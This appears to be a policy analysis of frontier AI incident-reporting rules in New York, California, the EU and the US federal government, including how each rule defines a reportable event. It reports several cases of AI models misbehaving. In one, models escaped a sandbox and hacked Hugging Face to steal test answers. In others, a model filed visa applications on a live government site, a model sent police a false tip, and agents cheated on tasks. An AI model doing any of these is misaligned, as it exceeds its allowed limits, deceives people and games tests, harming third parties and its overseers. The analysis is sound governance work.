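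The change in the definition of an incident probably matters most. As passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered events such as stolen weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Three of the four kinds of incident in the final text require actual harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press slightly overstated the change when it described a shift from early warning to documenting disasters. But a developer whose weights are stolen no longer has to report the theft until someone is injured or dies.

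The lower penalties also weaken the incentive to report. In the earlier example, reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million, and concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered. Under the June text, concealing a later violation would have cost $6 million on average at the maximum fine, so reporting would have been cheaper. Under the final text, concealment costs $600,000 on average, which is less than the cost of reporting.

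The rewrite removed the June text's less noticed requirement that developers record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the coverage of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

California's text also strengthened New York's bill in some ways. The June version did not require model reports or regular summaries of internal use, and its threshold for a catastrophe was twice as high as California's.

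### Who wanted New York's changes

Industry groups, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, lobbied hard against the original bill (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure*, 2025). Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran advertisements against Bores during his run for Congress. After the signing, the industry association Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a way to give companies clearer expectations across state lines.

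Sources quoted by Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked and that the association preferred some of the original wording. Both sides had helped raise money for her campaign, but her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough precision.

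The legislators won back several terms. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), they kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days, and secured a duty to report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, whereas California's must describe how it "approaches" them. The legislators also secured a dedicated office with wider powers than Cal OES.

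Hochul had the stronger position because a veto would have left New York with no law. A veto would also have hurt her politically, though, since polls showed 84% of New Yorkers in favour of the bill. Once she had signed, the legislators gained leverage in theory, because no formal rule obliged them to pass the amendments and the June text would have taken effect if they refused. But Hochul had changed about one in seven bills this way, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), and no legislature had ever broken such a deal. One that did could expect more vetoes.

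### Drafting the European Code

The European Union had already fixed the basic duties in the AI Act when work on the Code of Practice began, so the drafters could settle only how companies should carry them out. European standards bodies would normally do this, but they can take years, as Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*. The AI Office instead appointed 13 independent experts, who wrote the code in eleven months with contributions from more than 1,000 participants.

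The experts consulted widely but kept control of the text. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, then 354 on their first draft and 336 on their second, according to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also held separate workshops for companies that would have to follow the Code. Companies could use these to explain what was technically feasible, and also to press their case, an opportunity most other participants did not have. The AI Office required the experts to have no financial interests in the outcome.

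Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the working group on governance, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for voluntary reporting with Kolt. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the group on transparency, was also a lead author of California's expert report. The same few people therefore brought similar ideas about reporting to several forums, which may partly explain why the regimes resemble each other.

The third draft, from March 2025, contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. It dropped the key performance indicators, which officials would have used to judge compliance, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. A numerical indicator is easier to check than a written account, but companies may learn to satisfy the number without reducing the risk. The drafters worried about this, and their principles warned against using proxy metrics unnecessarily.

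The final safety chapter, published in July 2025, has ten commitments. It kept the model report and the duty to track and report serious incidents, but in some cases it lets companies submit the model report shortly after release. Earlier drafts had their own whistleblower protections, while the final text only refers to an existing EU directive that, according to Soder and Prović, probably would not protect employees in the United States. Since most of the leading developers are American, the AI Office lost a possible source of information about what companies leave out of their reports. The drafters credited participants' feedback for their revisions but did not say who had asked for which changes.

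The Code will need updating as models change. Each update applies only to companies that sign it, so a company that signed the original Code can refuse later additions, though not the duties in the AI Act itself.

### Rules that an agency can add

New York's legislators left some decisions to DIGIT. The final text from the New York State Senate allows the office to write rules that implement the law and to consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Its examples include reporting what happened after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office. Cal OES has no such broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so most changes to California's terms require a new law.

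Supporters of the June text could therefore ask DIGIT to restore part of what they lost. For instance, the office might require developers to report stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt. The wording seems broad enough for that, but a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately excluded such thefts and that an agency may not add them back. If DIGIT expects a lawsuit, it will probably begin with additions the statute explicitly mentions.

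Bargaining over agency rules also differs from bargaining over a bill. The agency usually publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency then decides. Developers cannot block a rule by withholding their consent. They have influence because they can threaten to sue and because they know more than officials do about what a new duty would cost.

### A schedule for one developer

In California, a large frontier developer that wants to submit its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly only has to notify Cal OES, while New York's statute requires the new schedule to be "agreed upon by the office".

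Because of that small difference, the default favors the developer in California and the state in New York. Suppose a developer wants to report every six months. In California it can announce that schedule, and an official who objects must show that six months is unreasonable, using facts that the developer mostly holds. In New York the official can decline without knowing anything about the developer's models, and DIGIT will continue to receive a summary every three months.

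It also matters who makes the proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that a party with the sole right to propose can often get close to what it wants if the other party must choose between that proposal and a fixed fallback. Suppose DIGIT has few staff and would prefer a summary every four months, while the developer would prefer one a year. The three-month fallback is one month from DIGIT's preference, so the office should accept anything up to five months. A developer that knows this will propose five. If DIGIT made the offer, it would propose four, and the developer would accept because four months suits it better than three.

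If DIGIT's ideal were two months, it would refuse any schedule longer than three. To get a longer one, the developer would have to offer something in return, such as notice within a week of starting to use a much more capable model internally. DIGIT might well prefer two detailed summaries a year plus these notices to four routine summaries. Such a trade helps both sides, and neither could have written it in advance into a statute for every company.

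DIGIT cannot use the clause to demand more frequent summaries, since only the developer may request a change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider whether to seek an agreement to reduce the frequency. This suggests that most requests will be for fewer summaries. The terms DIGIT accepts from the first applicants will matter because other companies will probably ask for the same.

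### The White House Super Intelligence Force

Federal officials have recently tried to obtain incident reports without a statute requiring them. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that President Trump created on 4 October, responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

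The demand did not specify how officials would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays a report by Axios. The task force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

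The task force asked Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these practices involve much more than notification, including preserving evidence, analysing root causes and reporting what staff learned.

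Developers have reasons to cooperate even though nobody can fine them for refusing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). A company that helps Michael now may influence the form a mandatory duty takes, or persuade officials that they do not need one. The public has less opportunity to take part in these talks than in ordinary rulemaking.

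Clayton wants a "candid" dialogue with companies, but he also wants the public to see the government as a "cop on the beat". These aims are in tension. Hoefer notes that a frank report may set out what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. Unless Michael's process limits such uses, companies will probably report promptly but briefly. His colleague Scott Kupor has said that the government will not rely on companies' own accounts, and has discussed independent audits.

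The federal process could also change developers' obligations to the states, because a state can accept federal guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules, even if that guidance is not binding federal law. If California and New York designated Michael's process, the terms negotiated for a voluntary federal scheme would become enforceable in those states for developers that chose to follow it.

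### The case for negotiating

Officials could avoid bargaining by writing the terms themselves and defending them in court. Philip Harter, an American administrative lawyer, argued against that approach in *Negotiating Regulations* (1982). He thought that in ordinary rulemaking each side addresses the agency rather than its opponents, and has reason to exaggerate its costs, hide its real priorities and prepare for a lawsuit. He proposed that the agency and representatives of the affected groups meet to agree on a draft rule, which the agency would then publish for comment as usual. Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

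Negotiation can help when the parties care about different things. Suppose a 72-hour deadline, rather than a slower one, leaves developers 2 units worse off and the agency 6 better off, while making full reports public leaves developers 9 worse off and the agency 4 better off. A fast, confidential report then produces a net gain of 4, and a slow, public one produces a net loss of 5. Developers should accept the fast, confidential version if they expect the agency to otherwise impose both duties, which would leave them 11 worse off. In written comments, a developer might oppose both duties equally strongly, and the agency would not learn that the developer minded publication far more than the deadline.

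Harter did not recommend the method for every rule. He thought it worked best with a limited number of parties, a deadline, several issues to trade, and enough power on each side that none could dictate the result. He also thought people could not bargain away fundamental values. The timing and detail of AI safety reports fit these conditions fairly well, because few companies build frontier models and each report involves several terms. Whether a company may release a dangerous model is less suited to bargaining.

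Cary Coglianese tested the promised benefits of negotiation in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, roughly three months less than its rules in general. Opponents went to court over six of the twelve negotiated rules he examined (50%), compared with 26% of EPA rules overall and 35% of significant ones. Coglianese concluded that negotiation saved no appreciable time and did not reduce litigation. It also created new disputes, such as over who should have a seat and what the agreement meant.

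Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that the comparison was unfair because Coglianese had included cases in which the negotiators never reached a full agreement or the agency departed from the agreement, and had treated minor lawsuits like major ones. But leaving out failed negotiations would make the method look better than it is, since an agency cannot know beforehand which talks will fail. Harter's point about lawsuits is stronger, because a company that sues over one technical clause may still accept the rest of a rule.

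Twelve rules are also a small sample. If opponents challenged negotiated rules at the same 35% rate as other significant rules, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five by chance. The agency chose which rules to negotiate, so the figures would understate the benefits of negotiation if it picked the most disputed rules and overstate them if it picked rules on which agreement looked likely. Coglianese's numbers therefore give little support to the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but they don't show that it causes them.

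Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed people involved in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and reported learning more from it. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of a better rule, because they may have won concessions at the public's expense. Learning is more relevant to AI, where officials lack information that companies have.

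The European Code took far less time than the EPA's rules, but negotiation alone may not explain the difference, because the experts did not need the participants' consent and the AI Act had already settled the hardest questions. Even so, the experts missed the original deadline of 2 May 2025 by about two months.

### The risk of capture

The more officials depend on companies for information, the more they may come to see problems as the companies do. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the rules they want because each company has much at stake, while the cost to each member of the public is small. In AI reporting, a handful of developers can pay specialists to follow every clause, while few voters will ever read an internal-use schedule.

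In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned against inferring capture merely because an industry liked the outcome. They would ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused this. Much of that evidence exists in New York, where penalties fell by 90%, several warning duties disappeared, and industry groups had spent heavily to weaken the bill. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators felt strong pressure from venture capitalists and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach.

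The evidence on what caused these terms is less complete. A governor might want uniform state laws even without being lobbied, particularly when the president is threatening to override the states, and Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had requested. Some changes in both states made the law stricter. The record shows that industry substantially influenced the two statutes, but not that companies controlled them. It is not yet clear how DIGIT or Cal OES will act.

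Officials' careers can create a similar concern. Before he joined the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future. Such a background may give an official useful knowledge of the industry as well as sympathy for it. Kupor has publicly supported independent checks, which is a reason not to assume he will favour his former colleagues.

Negotiation is safer when a legislature fixes a minimum that no later agreement may reduce and leaves only the means of meeting it open to bargaining. New York's default schedule partly works this way, because DIGIT can refuse any request to report less often. Agencies can also publish the terms they grant, with their reasons, so that outsiders can see whether one company has received special treatment.

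As a further safeguard, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that a public interest group have a full seat in the negotiations, with access to everything the regulator sees and the power to act if the regulator does not. This is difficult for AI because a summary of an unreleased model's dangers may contain trade secrets or help an attacker. An agency could instead admit a few outside experts who accept the same confidentiality duties as its own staff. They could not tell the public what a developer had disclosed, but they could object when officials agreed to accept too little.

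## Which events must be reported

Whether a developer must file an incident report depends on how the law defines an incident. New York's June 2025 bill defined incidents mainly by the risk they revealed, but the final text, like California's law, defines them mainly by the harm they cause. This difference mattered in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems and California officials said that state law did not require a report.

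### Harm, behaviour and capability

Under a harm trigger, a developer must report once an AI model has contributed to injury, death, damage or some other listed loss. Under a behaviour trigger, it must report when a model takes a listed action, such as disabling a monitor, whatever the result. Under a capability trigger, it must report when it learns that a model can do something dangerous, even if the model has never done it outside a test.

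Suppose a developer tests a model on a copy of a hospital's computer network, and the model breaks in. The developer has found a dangerous capability. If the model then leaves the test environment and enters a real hospital's network, a behaviour trigger applies, even if hospital staff lock it out before it changes anything. If it shuts down equipment and a patient dies, a harm trigger applies as well.

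Officials would hear about the patient's death without any AI law, but only the developer knows about the test result. Capability and behaviour triggers therefore give officials more new information, but they are also harder to define. People seldom disagree about whether someone has died, but they may disagree about whether a model deceived its developer, or how often it must succeed at a task to count as capable.

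Behaviour triggers can cover near misses, control incidents or both. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. If an agent follows its instructions but recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and a nurse notices in time, the event is only a near miss. An agent that deletes a customer's files without permission causes a control incident but not a near miss, because the harm has already happened.

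### The definitions in force

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and in the final RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes.

| Law | Event | Operative words | Injury or damage required? |
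|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | Access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, any bodily injury |
| Three states | Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, apparently more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Three states | Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, any bodily injury |
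| Three states | Deception of the developer | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |
| EU | Harm to people | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Yes |
| EU | Disruption of critical infrastructure | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Yes, disruption |
| EU | Breach of rights | "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | No, but a breach of law |
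| EU | Harm to property or the environment | "serious harm to property or the environment" | Yes |

The state thresholds produce odd results. If an agent escapes its developer's control and slightly injures one person, the developer must report it. If the agent instead destroys $900 million worth of data and injures nobody, the developer need not report it unless the agent also deceived the developer. In New York, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

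Deliberate misuse may also fall outside the state definition. Suppose a terrorist kills 20 people with a chemical weapon that a model helped to design. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and the death toll is below 50. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Even if more than 50 people died, the developer could point out that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in much the same form from other sources. The European definition would probably cover the attack, because the model indirectly led to a death.

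Only the deception clause can require an American developer to report an event before anyone suffers harm. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the event must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state laws do not define deception or loss of control.

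The deception clause applies only if a model deceives its developer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that in another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description in the case. The model misled the police, but the clause would apply only if it had also misled Anthropic.

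The EU definition has no counterpart to the deception clause, but it has lower thresholds for harm and includes violations of rights, which the state definition leaves out. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the European definition somewhat ambiguous. The Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, for instance, so a developer and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether a break-in that cost its victim $2 million was serious.

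### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

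The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception clause could make it reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each part of that clause applies. The models tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. But they may have just used every means available, and public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

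The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The models showed that they could attack a company without being instructed to, but a developer could argue that a breach that did little damage is far removed from an event that kills more than 50 people.

A clause with several uncertain requirements will rarely produce a report when the developer judges for itself whether it applies. If a company's lawyers think each of three requirements has an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance that the event meets all three is only about 22%. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials may need a detailed report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or poses a greater risk, yet the state definition requires a report only when these facts are present.

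California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. New York's June 2025 text would probably have covered it. Under that text, a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm was enough, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

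OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Other commentators doubt that the Act required a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), can support either view. A break-in at a company might be serious harm to property, but Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, and any disruption was probably reversible. The voluntary Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that its drafters considered them reportable even though the definition does not mention them.

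### The visa applications

Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website after its practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the government about the applications and said that these and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

No reporting law in force seems to cover this event. The applications hurt nobody, and there is no sign that the model hid them from Anthropic. A few incomplete forms are unlikely to count as serious harm in the EU.

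Officials might still want to know about the incident, because the model responded to a minor obstacle in a test by acting on a real system. If the model had been practising on a copy of a bank's payment page or a hospital's prescription system, the same response might have moved real money or ordered real drugs. Anthropic evidently saw a wider problem, because it has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models during the testing phase of training.

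### Wider definitions

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published voluntary practices whose definitions would cover such events. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether stated or implied. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment.

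The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both, since an AI agent that had escaped its limits attacked another company's computers.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads them sends the criminal a customer's files. This attack, called prompt injection, is not a control incident under the federal definition because the criminal instructed the agent. The distinction helps engineers, who would fix a hijacked agent differently from one that broke its limits unprompted. But a reporting law based only on control incidents would not cover the theft. The White House's Super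 Intelligence Force is looking at a broader set of events that includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

The federal definition also depends on limits that the developer chooses. If one company forbids its test agents to use the internet and another allows it, a visit to an outside website is a control incident only at the first. A strict company could therefore report more incidents than a lax one. Including implied limits reduces this problem, as does the agencies' advice that developers define what each agent is allowed to do.

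The agencies define a control near miss as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. For example, a firewall might stop an agent that tries to leave its test environment. This differs from the usual meaning of a near miss, which would include a control incident that harms nobody, such as the visa applications. The agencies ask developers to share both control incidents and control near misses with NIST and the NSA, but developers may refuse.

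GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that the law require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the American states, adding near misses would change the law more than adding these incidents, because the state definition already applies to models in internal use. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, but it fell outside California's law mainly because it caused too little harm.

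GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the failures, while officials would check the repairs and share the lessons across the industry. The brief also proposes piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports and calls for more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, five days passed before OpenAI said whose agent it was. Even a broad definition does not help if the developer does not know that its model caused the event.

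Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make some dangerous behaviour and capabilities reportable under federal law. According to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, the Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough to fall under the act. Their developers would have to report:

- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft
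- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

An event would not have to injure anyone to be reportable. A developer would have to report stolen weights, for example, even if the theft hurt nobody, which state law does not require. The bill has not become law, and which events qualify would depend largely on thresholds that the department would set after consulting developers, researchers and security officials.

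The table applies each definition to the two cases.

| Definition | Legal status | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: weights accessed, altered or stolen, with injury | In force in California; in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 | No, nobody was injured | No |
| State: catastrophe | Same | No, damage far below $1 billion | No |
| State: loss of control with injury | Same | No, nobody was injured | No |
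| State: deception of the developer | Same | Doubtful; California said the breach did not meet its threshold | Almost certainly not |
| New York's June 2025 text | Replaced before taking effect | Probably | Doubtful, because the added risk of critical harm is hard to show |
| EU serious incident | In force | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Probably not |
| Federal control incident | Voluntary | Yes | Probably, if the filings count as significant |
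| Federal control near miss | Voluntary | No, it was a full incident | Only if the filings were too minor to be an incident |
| GovAI's proposal | Recommendation | Yes | Probably, as a near miss during testing |
| Moran's bill | Not law | Probably, if Commerce had designated the models | Probably not |

Moran's bill would probably not cover the visa applications because the model did not, as far as anyone knows, try to evade oversight. It was trying to finish its task and used the wrong website. A list of alarming behaviours can therefore leave out events where a model ignores a limit without resisting control.

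### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

One reason California's legislators gave for requiring incident reports was to let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But none of the four events in their definition of an incident is the discovery of a capability. If a developer finds that an unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid, it need not file an incident report. State officials may learn of the finding from the developer's next internal-use summary, and the public may learn of it from the model report if the developer releases the model.

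Developers have a voluntary arrangement for such findings. In March 2025 Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, including capabilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the arrangement has led to safety improvements at member companies. But the companies have so far shared this information with one another, and the forum is still exploring how to share it with governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, found that the details of how companies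 implement and use the agreement were unclear.

A capability trigger needs a threshold, and the states could use one that already exists. Safety frameworks must describe how a developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. A law could require notice whenever a model crosses one of them. This would add little work because the developer would already be doing the assessment. However, the developer could set its thresholds so high that it would rarely have to notify anyone.

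The law would also have to specify how to measure the capability. Suppose a developer must report any model that succeeds in at least 10% of attempts at a dangerous task, and the developer tests a model with 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 39% chance of succeeding fewer than twice, in which case the developer would not have to report it. If the true rate is 20%, the chance is still 7%. More attempts would make the result more reliable, but a developer that wants to avoid reporting has reason to run few. A capability trigger, like other duties to disclose test results, works better alongside a duty to test thoroughly.

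### What near misses can teach

One argument for making near misses reportable is that they may far outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% minor or temporary harm, and 82% none. Another healthcare estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI. If it were 300, and one event a year caused serious harm, a law that covered both would bring officials about 300 reports a year, while a harm-only law would bring one.

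The argument also depends on near misses having the same causes as harmful events. The Hugging Face breach supports this. The models escaped from a test environment and attacked a real company because doing so helped them finish their task. If they had attacked a hospital instead, the consequences could have been much worse, but engineers would have had to fix the same weaknesses. Wei and Heim cite evidence that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once.

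Minor events can also be a poor guide to catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had treated its falling personal injury rate as evidence that its refining processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls had done little to prevent explosions. Likewise, an AI developer might stop its agents from submitting unwanted forms and learn nothing about whether its models could help somebody make a pathogen. Near misses are most useful when officials sort them by the harm they could have caused and by which safeguard failed.

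Another premise is that officials would not hear about these events without a legal duty. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents, so voluntary reporting sometimes works. But GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research, AI companies, the businesses their agents had attacked, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The disclosed cases don't show how many others remain secret. Anthropic discovered several of its own incidents only in late September, after they had ended, which suggests that even developers fail to notice some near misses.

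Finally, somebody must be able to use the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little benefit if the information stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want officials to share it with legislators, federal agencies, allied governments and, where appropriate, the public. Cal OES could probably recognise similar escapes from test environments at three companies. But it would need AI specialists, or help from a body such as NIST, to work out which change to the environments would prevent another.

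These premises support including near misses in some form, especially those that could easily have been severe. They do not show that every near miss needs its own report.

### How volume hides the signal

Requiring companies to report many individual events can produce mostly uninformative reports, as it has in trials of cancer drugs. American drug companies must quickly report certain serious and unexpected reactions during clinical trials. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration audited a sample of these expedited reports from cancer drug trials and found in 2016 that only 14% were informative. Cancer patients often become seriously ill for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a single case may reveal little about the drug.

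If only about one report in seven were useful, an agency that received ten a year could easily cope, but one that received thousands would be seriously burdened. Few companies build frontier models, but AI agents could still trigger thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 involves an attempt to break a limit, a rule covering every attempt would require 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year.

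The harm done by a large volume of reports depends on whether officials can identify the serious ones. Suppose an agency has time to study 100 reports a year. Under a narrow law it receives ten, all serious, and studies every one. Under a broad law it receives 1,000, including the same ten. If it cannot tell which are serious and picks 100 at random, it will study one of the ten on average.

Now suppose developers mark 50 reports as urgent, including nine of the ten serious ones. The agency studies those 50 first and finds nine serious cases, only one fewer than under the narrow law. In its remaining time it can check 50 of the other 950 reports, which gives it about a 5% chance of finding the tenth. The agency therefore depends heavily on developers' labels. A company could hide an embarrassing event among hundreds of trivial ones, and officials would need a penalty for serious mislabelling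 to discourage this.

The Frontier Model Forum argued for narrower definitions in a May 2026 brief. It said that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It wants regulators to write specific definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, with input from the companies that must report. The forum represents those companies, which have an interest in fewer duties. But its point about consistency holds, because an agency cannot compare two developers if one counts every blocked escape attempt and the other counts only successful ones.

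Narrow definitions have drawbacks too. Wei and Heim describe American laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification requirements. Companies failed to report breaches even when the thief had stolen the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague rules also made evasion easier. When the rules on handing over documents about vehicle defects were unclear, some car manufacturers told investigators that the problems were not defects or were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the investigators had identified.

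These cases suggest that breadth and vagueness are separate problems. "Any model that leaves its test environment without permission" covers many events but is fairly clear. "Loss of control causing bodily injury" covers few, yet people could disagree about what counts as "loss of control." Regulators can therefore widen a definition without making it vague, although they will then receive more reports.

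Pooling similar events can reduce the number of reports. Under FDA rules, drug companies report some common reactions only when an analysis of many cases suggests that the drug is causing them. An AI developer could likewise send a quarterly table showing how often its agents tried to leave their test environments, how often they succeeded and which safeguard stopped them. It would describe an event individually only if the behaviour was of a new kind or the consequences were potentially severe. The agency would receive four tables and a few detailed accounts a year instead of 36,500 reports.

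Arnold and Llerena suggest a related test for choosing those accounts, which is that developers should report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security measures. An event that passes the test today may become routine once it is understood, so Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to revise the list. DIGIT's rulemaking power in New York could probably serve this purpose.

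### Mandatory reports for severe events, voluntary reports for the rest

The Frontier Model Forum prefers that developers be legally required to report events that meet a precise threshold, and that they share lower-severity incidents and near misses voluntarily. The forum worries that a broad legal duty would discourage companies from sharing early warnings, particularly if something they shared voluntarily then became the subject of a mandatory report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed a broader system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

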